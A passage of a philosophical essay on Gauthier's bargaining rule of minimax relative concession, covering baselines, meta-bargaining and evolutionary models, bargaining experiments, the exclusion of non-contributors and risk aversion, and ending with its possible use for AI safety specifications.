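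When people cannot avoid each other, absence can be impossible to use as a baseline even if the facts are clear. In the two-factory example, suppose clean disposal costs the first owner $20,000 a year and the second $60,000, while the other factory's smoke costs the first owner $150,000 and the second $30,000. If both use clean disposal, the total gain is $100,000, as in the original example.

If each factory stood alone, its owner would have clean air without paying for clean disposal. Compared with the present, the first owner would be $150,000 better off and the second $30,000. No agreement can give them both this much, because that would take $180,000 and together they can gain at most $100,000. So if the baseline is what each owner would have in the other's absence, there is no surplus to divide, even though both would benefit from a deal.

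Gauthier's baseline is what people have after interacting within the limits of the proviso. He asks how each would have fared in the other's absence only to test whether someone has broken the proviso, so he does not need to give every party what it would have had alone. But it is unclear how the proviso applies to the factories. Clean disposal would leave each owner worse off than if the other did not exist, so the exception for avoiding a loss of one's own seems to permit the smoke. The proviso also requires full compensation for the effects of one's actions on others, however, which seems to forbid the smoke.

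Non-agreement is a much easier baseline to use here. If the talks fail, both factories will keep polluting, and the owners can measure their gains from that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the initial situation in a social contract plays the role of the "no agreement position" in bargaining theory. Nobody has a reason to accept less than they would get without an agreement, whatever they might have had in an imaginary world without neighbors.

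The drawback of measuring from non-agreement is that we take existing power and law for granted, including Ida's toll. The baseline is also easy to manipulate. If Ida doubles the toll to $8,000 just before the talks, the baseline becomes $28,000 and $12,000, and her share under the agreement rises from $34,000 to $38,000. Anyone who uses this baseline therefore needs to say which ways of improving one's position count. The same question arises about the fallback when parties cannot agree on a specification for an AI system. A limited version of the proviso could exclude gains from force, fraud and charges like the toll, without asking how people would have lived alone. But it would still need a moral defense against a party that profits from them.

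### The other end of the scale

Maximal claims can also introduce inequality into the bargain, because people who would do equally well alone can have very different claims. In a comment that Lehning reports, Cohen points out that nobody would watch the ice hockey star Wayne Gretzky if everyone lived in isolation. Gretzky would pick fruit and be no better off than people with no talent for the game. His talent becomes valuable only in society, where it raises what he can contribute and claim.

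Suppose Kim and Lou can open a workshop only if both take part, and only one can use it at a time. Kim can earn $100 in a full day there, and Lou $20. Without the workshop they earn nothing, so both baselines are zero. If each keeps what they make, Kim's maximal claim is $100 and Lou's is $20. The rule gives each of them half the day, so Kim earns $50 and Lou $10. Their relative concessions are equal, but Kim's gain is five times Lou's.

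Lou might suggest equal earnings instead. If Kim worked for one sixth of the day and Lou for the rest, each would earn $16.67. Kim could reply that this wastes most of what the workshop can produce. Lou could accept that and still ask why the $100 that Kim will never receive should affect how much he gets.

In *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, Braybrooke questioned whether the social inequalities that Gauthier's principle preserves are acceptable. He quoted Jeremy Taylor, a seventeenth-century clergyman, who thought that a person's gifts deserve no more praise than being born in Italy. Braybrooke also doubted that the most spectacular contributions are the most valuable. He suggested that without a basketball star like Wilt Chamberlain, society could get almost as much amusement from games between players five and a half feet tall.

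This second point could reduce Chamberlain's claim under Gauthier's own limit on claims, since Chamberlain adds little if the audience would enjoy the shorter players almost as much. But how much he adds depends on which substitutes we consider, and he and the audience have opposite interests in that choice.

Gauthier replied in *Justified Inequality?* (1982). In the passages Lehning quotes, Gauthier requires that every cooperator benefit from the presence of every other, and that they divide the gains in a way to which they "would at the outset voluntarily consent". Lou benefits from Kim's presence because he would earn nothing without her. But he would also benefit under an equal split of the earnings, so the first requirement does not favor either division.

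Braybrooke (1982), in *Inequalities Not Conceded Yet*, answered that Gauthier's thinking had changed since the work Braybrooke had criticized, but he kept two of his objections. He saw no uniquely attractive principle for deciding what bargain people would make on entering a social contract. He also thought it hard to persuade people to respect maximal claims when they may lose by doing so. Lou is in this position because he has to treat Kim's $100 as a reason for accepting less.

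Some of this inequality disappears if Kim can pay Lou. She could then work the whole day and share the $100. Either could receive all of it, so both would have a claim of $100 and the rule would give each $50. Lou's claim therefore depends on his skill and on which payments the parties count as possible. Payments help less when the benefit is something like health or satisfying work, which one person cannot simply hand to another.

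Gauthier also tries to keep some existing inequalities out of the claims. Suppose Lou earns so little because the local guild trained only Kim. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier calls a social structure unfair if it encourages men to develop abilities that it represses in women. He thinks benefits should reflect what each person would have contributed with similar opportunities and encouragement. By that standard, the right measure of Lou's claim is what he could have earned with Kim's training, not his $20. It may be impossible to work out how much he could have earned.

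Gauthier lets natural differences between the parties affect the bargain, except that he gives everyone an equally skilled negotiator so that nobody gains from being a better talker. Lehning calls this ad hoc, since bargaining skill is a mental ability like many others that Gauthier allows people to profit from. Gauthier told Lehning that he separates productive abilities from skills like bargaining. That distinction makes sense if shares should reflect contributions, but a good negotiator who cares only about her own interests would want a reason to give up her best asset.

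Gauthier agreed with Rawls that nobody deserves their productive talent, but he denied that this makes it wrong to benefit from it. He argued that people bring their natural capacities to society, so those capacities should help determine what they get from it. If Kim is simply more talented than Lou, this argument may answer the objection that she has no right to benefit from her luck, but it does not give Lou a self-interested reason to accept $10 when he could hold out for more.

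## Do bargainers or populations settle on it in practice?

Some tests of minimax relative concession do not depend on Gauthier's premises. Theorists have modeled parties who bargain over which rule to use and populations that learn their rules by trial and error, and experimenters have watched people bargain for real money. If these bargainers and populations regularly settle on something other than Gauthier's outcome, that counts against the claim that bargainers would accept his rule. Settling on his outcome would not prove it rational or fair, since people also settle into foolish and oppressive customs.

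### Bargaining over the rule

In the four-corner example, the first party prefers Gauthier's rule, which gives it 6.67, and the second prefers the Nash solution, which gives it 4. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) proposed a procedure for disputes like this, in which each party names a solution and demands what that solution would give it. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. If they conflict, the parties strike out every outcome that gives either of them more than its demand, apply their solutions to the smaller feasible set, and compare demands again.

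Demands of 6.67 and 4 conflict, so the parties rule out everything above those amounts. The Nash solution to the smaller set is still (6, 4), because it is independent of irrelevant alternatives. Gauthier's rule measures concessions from maximal claims, which have now fallen to 6.67 and 4, so it selects (6.25, 3.75). The first party then demands 6.25, which becomes its new maximal claim. Its later demands fall to 6.10, 6.04 and so on toward 6, while the second party keeps demanding 4, so they end up at (6, 4).

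If both parties name the Nash solution, neither can gain by switching to another, because the other party's demand stays the same however the set shrinks and leaves at most the Nash share. If both name some other solution, that solution gives one of them less than the Nash solution would in at least one bargaining problem, and that party gains by switching.

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that only the Nash solution is in equilibrium for every two-party problem. The proof covers solutions that are Pareto-efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant, and that never make a party worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel 2002) reaches the same result through a different procedure, which works for any number of parties and lets them name any solution.

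Van Damme's procedure can waste part of the surplus. If the first party names the Nash solution and the second names Gauthier's rule, they demand and receive 6 and 3.33, leaving 0.67 unclaimed. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) criticized the procedure for failing to guarantee Pareto efficiency and found a modified version that still favors the Nash solution.

A bigger problem is that other procedures favor other solutions. As *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2002) recounts, Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution became the only one that is always in equilibrium. Chun's version could waste part of the surplus, and the 2002 paper fixes this while still favoring the same solution. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure in turn, and only equal gains are then always in equilibrium.

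Parties who disagree about the rule can therefore disagree about the procedure for choosing it. In the four-corner example, the first party would ask for Chun's procedure and the second for van Damme's. Before appealing to Chun's result, Gauthier must explain why rational people would use that procedure, just as he would have to explain who would run Moulin's auction.

### People who trade places

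Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, studied what happens when people with different bargaining rules keep meeting one another. Members of a large population meet in pairs, and each pair faces a bargaining problem drawn at random from a fixed collection. Each person applies their own rule to the problem. More people adopt a rule if its users earn more than people using other rules.

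If both people get only their baselines whenever their rules disagree, any rule can last once everyone uses it. A newcomer with a different rule gets the same as everyone else when the rules agree and only the baseline when they don't. To avoid this uninformative result, Bruner lets people who disagree use a procedure much like van Damme's. They strike out every outcome that gives either person more than the larger of the two amounts the rules recommend for that person, and then apply the rules again.

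Bruner compares the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, equal gains, and the utilitarian solution, which maximizes the sum of the gains. He calls a rule neutrally stable if, in a population that uses it, a few newcomers with another rule can never do better than the existing members. Only the utilitarian solution is neutrally stable for every collection of bargaining problems.

Kim and Lou's shared workshop illustrates why. Someone in Kim's position can earn $100 in a full day, and someone in Lou's can earn $20. Bruner assumes that each person is equally likely to be in either position, so what matters is the average earnings across the two positions.

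| Rule | Kim's position | Lou's position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Gauthier's rule or the Nash solution | $50 | $10 | $30 |
| Equal gains | $16.67 | $16.67 | $16.67 |

If everyone uses Gauthier's rule, they earn $30 on average. A utilitarian who joins them never changes his recommendation, while the other person's recommendation changes each time the feasible set shrinks. The other person first recommends $50 for Kim's position, then $66.67, $75 and $80, with the amount approaching $100. The utilitarian therefore averages $50, and his rule spreads.

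Utilitarians cannot enter a population that insists on equal gains, because neither side would give way. People who use Gauthier's rule can enter because they give way to the majority and get $16.67 like everyone else, and they average $30 when they meet one another. Once they have taken over, utilitarians can enter in turn, so in this model Gauthier's rule helps a population move away from equal gains but does not last.

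Van Damme and Bruner reach different conclusions mainly because their bargainers want different things. Van Damme's parties know which side they are on, and each wants more for itself. Bruner's people keep switching sides, so they do best under the rule with the highest average. Bruner also measures amounts of a resource rather than utilities, so it is meaningful to add different people's gains, and assumes that everywhere on the efficient frontier, one person can gain only if the other loses. Van Damme's theorem covers only scale-invariant solutions, which excludes the utilitarian solution and equal gains.

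Someone who was always in Lou's position would get nothing under the utilitarian rule and would prefer any of the others. Bruner accepts that it is not always reasonable to assume people have equal chances of being in each position. The assumption resembles Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, which Gauthier rejected. Bruner's result is therefore a stronger objection to Gauthier's rule as a custom among people who trade places than as an agreement between people whose advantages are fixed.

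### A test of Gauthier's just people

Bruner also tests the kind of population Gauthier had in mind. In *Morals by Agreement*, a just person follows minimax relative concession with people she believes will do the same, and maximizes her own utility with everyone else. This protects her from egoists, who were Gauthier's main concern.

Bruner introduces people who care about fairness but disagree with Gauthier about what it requires. They demand their utilitarian share whatever anyone else does. A just person who meets one of them can accept the utilitarian outcome or let the bargain fail, and she has no reason to refuse if she maximizes her utility. In the workshop, utilitarians average $50 when they bargain with just people, while just people average only $30 with one another. The utilitarians therefore spread, and a few just people entering a utilitarian population cannot displace them.

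The comparison may seem unfair because the utilitarians are stubborn and the just people are not, so Bruner also considers flexible utilitarians, who use their own rule only with one another. When one of them meets a just person, both base their demands on how earlier meetings of this kind went. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1993 that similar learning leads to the Nash solution, so Bruner supposes that the mixed pairs would end up there. In one of his examples, the Nash solution gives each person 2 units, while people who follow Gauthier's rule average 1.91 with one another, so the utilitarian newcomers would again do better than the just majority. Bruner offers this argument as a sketch rather than a proof and describes his models as exploratory.

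A defender of Gauthier could object that these just people should refuse the stubborn utilitarians' terms. Gauthier also argued for narrow compliance, and a narrowly compliant person would rather close the workshop than accept terms as unfair as letting someone else have it all day. The stubborn utilitarians would then earn nothing from the majority and could not spread. Bruner notes that Gauthier's just people will sometimes cooperate on terms close to their own, so newcomers whose rule differs only a little might still establish themselves. But the just people can resist more extreme demands only if they are prepared to refuse a bad deal even when refusing leaves them worse off.

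### How a custom takes hold

People often follow a rule because it is customary, without having compared it with others. A landowner and a sharecropper may split the harvest equally just because each expects the other to insist on it. *Conventional Contracts* (Young 1998) models how such expectations develop in a large population. People know some precedents and choose the best reply to them, apart from some inertia and occasional random errors. In the long run, this process tends to select efficient contracts with payoffs near the middle of the efficient frontier.

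A simple version of the model shows how this can lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Employers and workers meet in pairs, and each names a contract. If they name the same one, they carry it out, and otherwise both get nothing. Each person looks at a sample of the other group's recent choices and chooses the best reply. Now and then, someone names a contract at random.

Suppose the customary contract gives workers two thirds of what their best contract would, and several employers have named that best contract by mistake. If these mistakes make up a fraction *p* of a worker's sample, she expects *p* × 1 from asking for the best contract and (1 − *p*) × 2/3 from sticking to custom. She will ask for the best contract once *p* exceeds 40 per cent. If enough workers do this, employers will start to expect it, and the custom will change.

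For a group with a relative gain of *r*, the critical fraction is *r*/(1 + *r*), which falls as *r* falls. A custom is therefore easiest to upset through the group with the smaller relative gain. The most durable custom makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible, which is what Gauthier's rule requires. In the four-corner example, mistakes must reach 40 per cent to upset his outcome, 37.5 per cent to upset the Nash solution and 30 per cent to upset equal gains.

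This holds only if each party's best contract leaves the other with little or nothing, as in the four-corner example. Otherwise, the long-run outcome may only come close to Gauthier's. The samples must also be large. With a sample of 20, it takes eight mistakes to upset either Gauthier's outcome or the Nash solution, so the model no longer separates them.

The errors must also be blind, meaning that people make them without regard to self-interest. In the example, employers mistakenly name the contract that is best for workers and possibly worst for themselves. If people err only in their own favor, such mistakes don't happen, and the threat to a custom comes from demands for slightly more than the usual share. The Nash solution is the custom that best withstands those demands.

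In Young's 1993 model, people play the demand game, in which each names a share instead of a whole contract. If employers sometimes ask for slightly more than usual, a worker can give up a small amount to avoid a breakdown. She compares that loss with what she gets now, as Zeuthen's bargainers do, and the best contract she could imagine doesn't matter. This again leads to the Nash solution. Whether a population learns Gauthier's rule or Nash's can therefore depend on a detail such as whether people propose complete contracts or only their own shares.

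The long run may also be very long. If each of 20 sampled entries has a 1 per cent chance of being the relevant mistake, the chance that exactly eight are is about one in 90 billion. Real mistakes may cluster, as when people copy one another, but a society could still keep an inferior custom for many generations.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf also treats bargaining solutions as conventions that people learn through repeated dealings. His learners can settle on a variety of divisions. Young's model favors one custom over the long run because random errors keep upsetting the others. Without those errors, people may keep whatever division they first learned to expect.

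Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norms are easiest for a society to sustain when people can impose an outcome that violates the norm, but only at a cost to themselves. Depending on what he assumes about these costs, the answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money. Gauthier's rule is thus a possible custom, but Gauthier needs a reason to expect the conditions that favor it.

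### Bargaining in the laboratory

Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining* tested Nash's axioms in 1974 with thirty pairs of people under three sets of conditions. Their agreements were consistent with symmetry and with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that Gauthier's rule violates. This goes against Luce and Raiffa's expectation that a person whose share is capped would settle for less. But it does not show that people use the Nash solution, since people who split the money equally would behave the same way.

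The pairs in Nydegger and Owen's experiment consistently violated scale invariance, a property that Nash's solution and Gauthier's rule share. Suppose that 60 tokens are worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. If utility rises in proportion to money, both solutions give each person 30 tokens. For the two to get equal amounts of money, the first would have to get 20 tokens and the second 40. Nydegger and Owen suggested that people compare their gains with each other's whenever they can.

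These experiments could not measure how much the money was worth to each person. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) avoided this problem by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each person could win a prize of their own, and 40 per cent of the tickets gave them a 40 per cent chance of winning it. Since each person either wins the prize or does not, the chance of winning can serve as their utility, however much they like money.

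Changing the size of a person's prize changes only the scale of that person's utility, so it should not affect the agreement. If the prizes are $10 and $30, Gauthier's rule and the Nash solution both give each person half the tickets, whether or not the two people know each other's prizes.

But this knowledge did affect what people agreed on. They tended to split the tickets equally when they knew only their own prizes, but moved toward equal expected winnings when they knew both, which in the example would give the person with the $10 prize 75 per cent of the tickets. Nalebuff's *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* reports nine results from one of these games. Three pairs chose exactly equal gains, five came close, and one came close to maximizing the total.

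Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied which of the two people had the information. They found that some effects depended on who knew what, and others on whether it was common knowledge, meaning that both people knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on.

Gauthier could answer that these people cared about how their winnings compared with the other person's. If so, the chance of winning no longer measures their utility, and they are not the mutually indifferent bargainers he describes. This answer protects his argument about ideal bargainers, but it makes the rule less plausible as a standard of fairness that ordinary people would recognize, because many people compare money when they can and the rule leaves out that comparison.

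People also respond less to their baselines than either solution predicts. Suppose two people are dividing $20 and their baselines are $8 and $2. If utility rises in proportion to money, both solutions give them $13 and $7, and each extra dollar in a person's baseline raises their share by 50 cents. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) let people earn their baselines and then bargain, either in the demand game or without a fixed structure. In about a quarter of the cases, one person's baseline was more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. People still made less use of strong baselines than the theory predicts. In other experiments with free-form bargaining, some pairs agreed on an equal split that left one of them below their baseline.

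*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than to Nash's. But the experiment compared Nash's solution with Kalai's proportional solution, a different rule that keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio and makes them equal when the parties have equal bargaining power. The results favored the proportional solution, so they support equal gains more than they support Gauthier's rule.

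Other evidence against Nash does not help Gauthier much either. Hey and Suckling (2006) asked pairs to agree on one of three alternatives: two that each favored one person, and a compromise that Nash's axioms ruled out. The pairs chose the compromise fairly often. This shows that people like compromises, but many rules besides Gauthier's lead to them.

People might still adopt Gauthier's rule if someone taught it to them. *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) describes an experiment in which different groups learned to use four different bargaining solutions in the demand game and then kept playing for a long time. In the long run, the median subject behaved as though optimizing, often to within a fraction of a penny. People can therefore be expected to keep a learned rule only while it is close to the best reply to what others do.

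## How does the rule treat weak parties and those with nothing to offer?

Suppose that Ann and Bea, who can earn $80,000 together, have a neighbor, Dev, who is too ill to work. If he joined them, they would still earn $80,000. Gauthier lets people claim only surplus that they help to produce, so Dev has nothing to claim and therefore nothing to concede. The rule leaves him out of the bargain rather than giving him a small share.

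Carl has a different complaint. He takes part, adds $20,000 to what Ann and Bea can earn, and gets $9,100, but he can still ask whether these terms are fair to someone in a weak position.

### Outside the bargain

Gauthier knew that his theory excluded people like Dev. In *Morals by Agreement*, he writes that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In a note, he says the elderly are not the main problem, because they paid for their care by working earlier. He is more troubled by people whose care costs more than they could ever produce. He thinks talk of helping them live productive lives hides an issue that nobody wants to face.

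Besides losing a share of the money, Dev loses the protection of the Lockean proviso, because in Gauthier's theory people acquire rights against each other only when they can expect to gain from cooperating. If Ann and Bea wanted his house, the theory would not count it as unjust for them to take it. They might still be kind to him, but he could not demand it. People who are affected by an AI system, but whose cooperation its developers don't need, could be in a similar position.

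Contractarians such as Gauthier are explicit that the agreement is hypothetical, so Eggers calls it a misunderstanding to think the theory excludes people because they cannot make agreements. A small child cannot sign a contract, but we can still ask what terms would benefit both the child and everyone else. Dev can sign one, but he is excluded because the others gain nothing from an agreement with him.

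Allen Buchanan (1990), in *Justice as Reciprocity Versus Subject-Centered Justice*, traced the disagreement to two views of what gives a person a claim to justice. If justice is reciprocity, the claim comes from his ability to contribute to the cooperative surplus, whereas if justice is subject-centered, it comes from his own characteristics, such as having needs or being able to form plans for his life. On the second view, Dev has the same basic claims as Ann and Bea, whether or not he is useful to them.

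In *The Morality of Inclusion* (1993), Buchanan added that the ability to contribute depends partly on the form of cooperation a society has chosen. Someone who cannot learn to read may be a good farmhand but have nothing to offer an office. If a village of farmers decides to become clerks, it turns him from a contributor into a dependent. It seems he should have a say in that decision, but he has one only if the bargain is among the farmers rather than the future clerks. Minimax relative concession cannot settle who takes part, because the parties' claims are among its inputs.

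Martha Nussbaum (2006), in *Frontiers of Justice*, argued that the social contract tradition conflates the question of who chooses a society's principles with the question of whose lives those principles are for. Its theorists imagine contractors of roughly equal powers who can all be productive, and who choose principles for people like themselves. People with severe mental or physical impairments are considered later, if at all. Nussbaum thinks society owes them a decent life because of their human dignity, regardless of what they can contribute in return.

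The people who look after them can also lose out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Eva Kittay's point that a contract will tend to give too little weight to the needs and interests of caregivers. This could happen under Gauthier's rule. If Bea gives up half her working hours to care for Dev, she adds less to what she and Ann can earn, and her work for Dev adds nothing to the surplus because he cannot pay for it.

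### Ways of bringing them in

One reply is that very few people have nothing to offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Becker argued that many disabled people already contribute, and that others could do so with rehabilitation or changes to their workplaces, which society would often gain by paying for. For people who could not contribute even then, he proposed social insurance that everyone would have reason to join.

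The insurance works well for people who don't know whether they will need it. Suppose one person in a hundred needs care costing $20,000 a year, so an equal premium would be $200. A woman who knows her risk is one in a thousand would pay $200 for cover worth about $20. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, so she would object to the equal premium.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that disabled people can also contribute trust. Cooperation is easier when people trust one another, and someone who depends on others for care can help build that trust by not assuming that they will betray her. This considerably widens what counts as a contribution, but a self-interested bargainer would want to know how much one more person's trust is worth to her, and in many cases it may be worth less than the care costs.

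Vanderschraaf gives a bolder reply in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011). He defines the vulnerable, in words that Sugden quotes, as people "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the cooperative surplus". He denies his critics' assumption that a society based on mutual advantage would owe benefits only to contributors. He uses a repeated game between people who can provide help and people who need it to show that self-interested people can sustain a custom of helping the vulnerable.

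In a simplified example, a village has ten people who can help others and two who never can. Every month one villager, chosen at random, needs help that is worth $50 to them, and one of the able villagers can provide it at a cost of $10. By custom, villagers help everyone in good standing. Anyone who refuses loses their good standing permanently, but the two who cannot help never lose theirs.

On average, an able villager receives help once a year and gives it 1.2 times, so she gains $50 − $12 = $38. If she refused to help one of the two, she would save $10 once but lose $38 a year from then on. Unless she plans to leave within about three months, she does better by helping, even if she doesn't care about them.

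But a custom of helping only people who can help in return would sustain itself just as well. Each able villager would then help once a year instead of 1.2 times and would gain $40. The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that Vanderschraaf's convention is not mutually advantageous. In his reading of the philosopher David Hume, it creates moral obligations of humanity but not of justice.

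Whether the village's custom is mutually advantageous depends on the baseline. All twelve people gain compared with a village where nobody helps anybody, but the ten able villagers each lose $2 a year compared with the narrower custom. Gauthier's bargainers would choose the narrower custom, because they know that they are able and would not pay for help they will never need. So Vanderschraaf's reply shows that self-interest can maintain protection for the vulnerable where it is already customary, but not that self-interested people would agree to it at the start.

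*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates two charges. The first is that a theory of mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable. A single possible society that does so is enough to refute this, and Vanderschraaf has described one. The second is that the protection is only contingent, and the paper accepts that mutual advantage theorists cannot guarantee it. This charge is more serious for someone in Dev's position, who needs to know what he can count on in the society where he lives.

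### Other people's concern

Dev could also have rights because a friend, Bea, insisted on them as a condition of her agreement. Andrew Cohen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, imagined a similar case in which Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing of his own. If she agrees and later harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob.

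In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) claims that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics and Gauthier himself sometimes suggest. He thinks it can justify equal moral standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment. He also allows that some beings may have more standing than others.

Julia Tanner objected that this kind of protection depends on what the contractors happen to care about, so a person nobody loves would have none. Bob may love dogs but not care about rats, and he may stop insisting on Rosko's rights when they become burdensome.

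If we protect Dev by dropping the assumption that bargainers are indifferent to one another, the bargainer who cares about him has to pay for his care alone. Gauthier's rule gives Ann and Bea $40,000 each. Suppose Bea is Dev's sister, his care costs $10,000, and she values a dollar spent on him as much as a dollar spent on herself. The rule counts the $10,000 as part of Bea's gain, because spending it on Dev satisfies one of her preferences. The money therefore comes out of her half, and Ann still gets $40,000.

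### A theory of part of morality

Moehler limits the role of mutual advantage in *Minimal Morality* (2018) by dividing morality into two levels. At the first, people live by the moral ideals they share, which may include duties to people who can give nothing back. At the second, they follow a principle based on self-interest alone when they have to settle a conflict with others whose moral views are too different from their own.

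This makes exclusion much less shocking, since the second level was not meant to cover everything we owe to each other. If Ann and Bea belong to a community that thinks it must care for the sick, Dev's claims come from that shared belief, and the bargain over their earnings does not cancel those claims.

But Dev's protection depends on people holding the belief. If Ann's community shares it and a neighboring one doesn't, the two may have to fall back on self-interest to decide who pays for Dev's hospital, and then his needs count only if one side raises them. Moehler's division also gives up much of Gauthier's aim of giving moral constraints a hold on people who don't already share our moral ideals, who are the people Dev most needs protection from.

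In the later *A Society of Individuals* (2016), Gauthier sketches a society that exists to help its members pursue their own good and must try to accommodate their various reasonable views. He gives every adult member equal citizenship and a right to take part in choosing governments. This helps a disabled adult who counts as a member, but it doesn't explain why self-interested people would count him as one.

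Lina Eriksson (2024) considers several replies to the objection and thinks that none of them solves the problem. She points to the strong intuition that justice matters most for people who would otherwise die, live in misery or depend on the changing goodwill of others. The replies show that a society of self-interested people need not neglect Dev, but they don't give such people a reason to include him in the bargain when they would do better without him. Without that reason, Gauthier's theory is incomplete as an account of justice.

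### The price of caution

People who do take part can get poor terms because they are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble that pays the same on average. Suppose two parties can split one unit of some good however they like, and both get nothing if they disagree. The first party's utility equals its share, and the second party's equals the square root of its share. The second party therefore values a guaranteed quarter of the unit as much as an even chance of the whole, since √0.25 = 0.5.

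The two factory owners were in this position when the second was close to bankruptcy, and the shares are the same here. The second party gets a share *y* of 0.38 under Gauthier's rule, where 1 − *y* = √*y*, and 0.33 under the Nash solution, which maximizes (1 − *y*)√*y*. If the second party were as indifferent to risk as the first, it would get 0.50 under both rules.

The more cautious the second party is, the less it gets:

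| Second party's utility | Certain share worth an even chance of the whole | Share under Gauthier's rule | Share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of its share | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Fourth root of its share | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Tenth root of its share | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Gauthier's rule is more favourable to the cautious party than Nash's in this example, but it sets no minimum. In the last row, the cautious party gets 16 per cent of the good, although its relative gain, measured in its own utility, is 84 per cent.

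Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981), in *Risk Aversion and Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that the pattern is general when two parties bargain over riskless outcomes. A party never does worse, and usually does better, when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This holds for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

If we measure the opponent's utility from 0 at its baseline to 1 at its maximal claim, greater risk aversion leaves those two ends where they are and raises the utility of the outcomes between them. The old agreement therefore gives the opponent a larger relative gain than before, while the other party's is unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires equal relative gains, so the opponent has to give something up.

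Gauthier's bargainers have no obvious reason to accept this. In Zeuthen's model, a cautious party gives way because it fears a breakdown. Gauthier's bargainers are sure to reach an agreement, and in this example the agreement contains no gamble either. The second party gets 0.38 instead of 0.50 because of how it would choose between lotteries it will never face. Its attitude to risk enters the bargain only because theorists derive utilities from such choices.

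A defender of the rule can answer that the square root may also describe someone who cares a great deal about getting some of the good and much less about getting more. She might then be well satisfied with 0.38. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do not distinguish her from someone who values each additional bit equally but is afraid of losing. The near-bankrupt factory owner may both care less about getting more and fear losing. People with little to fall back on have good reason to be cautious, so the rule will often favor the party that was already better off.

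Gauthier could not remove the effect of caution as easily as he removed differences in bargaining skill. To correct for it, he would have had to replace the parties' utilities with some other measure of how much each benefits, and he chose relative concession to avoid needing one.

### When caution helps

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that the effect can reverse when some agreements are gambles that may leave a losing party worse off than if it had refused to take part. The Nash solution can then favor the more cautious party.

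The same thing can happen under Gauthier's rule. Suppose that Nia and Omar have only $1,000 each. Together they can buy a machine that would be worth $4,000 to either of them. They cannot share or sell it, so they have to draw lots, and the winner cannot compensate the loser, who ends up with nothing. If neither minds risk, each would want at least a 25 per cent chance of winning. The rule gives each a 50 per cent chance.

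Now suppose that Omar's utility is the square root of the money he ends up with. He then needs at least a 50 per cent chance of winning, because √1,000 is half of √4,000. Nia will still accept as little as 25 per cent, so Omar's chance must lie between 50 and 75 per cent. Each person's utility rises in proportion to their own chance of winning, so the rule and the Nash solution both give Omar the midpoint, 62.5 per cent. Omar's caution raises the minimum chance he will accept, so Nia has to offer him better terms.

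With a fourth-root utility, he would get about 73 per cent. With a tenth-root utility, he would want at least 87 per cent, which is more than Nia is willing to give him, so they would not buy the machine.

Caution helps Omar because he has $1,000 to lose. A party whose baseline is close to its worst possible outcome has little to lose by agreeing and a lot to lose by refusing. Its position is more like that of the cautious party who got 0.38.

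### What the rule protects

The rule guarantees that no agreement leaves any participant below the baseline, so a strong party cannot use the bargain itself to make a weak one worse off. The baseline may still be very low if it reflects earlier coercion. The guarantee also covers only expected utility, so if Omar loses the draw, he is $1,000 poorer than if he had stayed at home.

The rule also never sacrifices anyone's relative gain for a larger total. Suppose ten people can choose between two agreements. The first gives each of them 50 per cent of their possible gain. The second gives nine of them 90 per cent and the tenth 40 per cent. A rule that added up the relative gains would choose the second, with a total of 8.5 against 5. Minimax relative concession chooses the first, because the largest concession under it is 50 per cent, while the tenth person would have to concede 60 per cent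 under the second. If the nine want the second agreement, they have to raise the tenth person's relative gain to at least 50 per cent.

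## Does the rule suit AI safety specifications that bind parties of unequal power?

A safety specification for an AI system can affect a company that profits from the system, residents who use it and bear some of its risks, and bystanders who bear risks without benefiting. Minimax relative concession has some appeal as a way to settle their differences, because it works with each party's own scale of utility and never leaves a participant below the baseline. But the company may be able to deploy the system without anyone's agreement. If so, it has little reason to bargain from a baseline that the others would find fair.

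### What a proof leaves open

Testing can rarely show that an AI system has no remaining faults. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving systems a mathematical safety guarantee instead. The guarantee requires three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that, if the world model is accurate, the system satisfies the specification. The evidence may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

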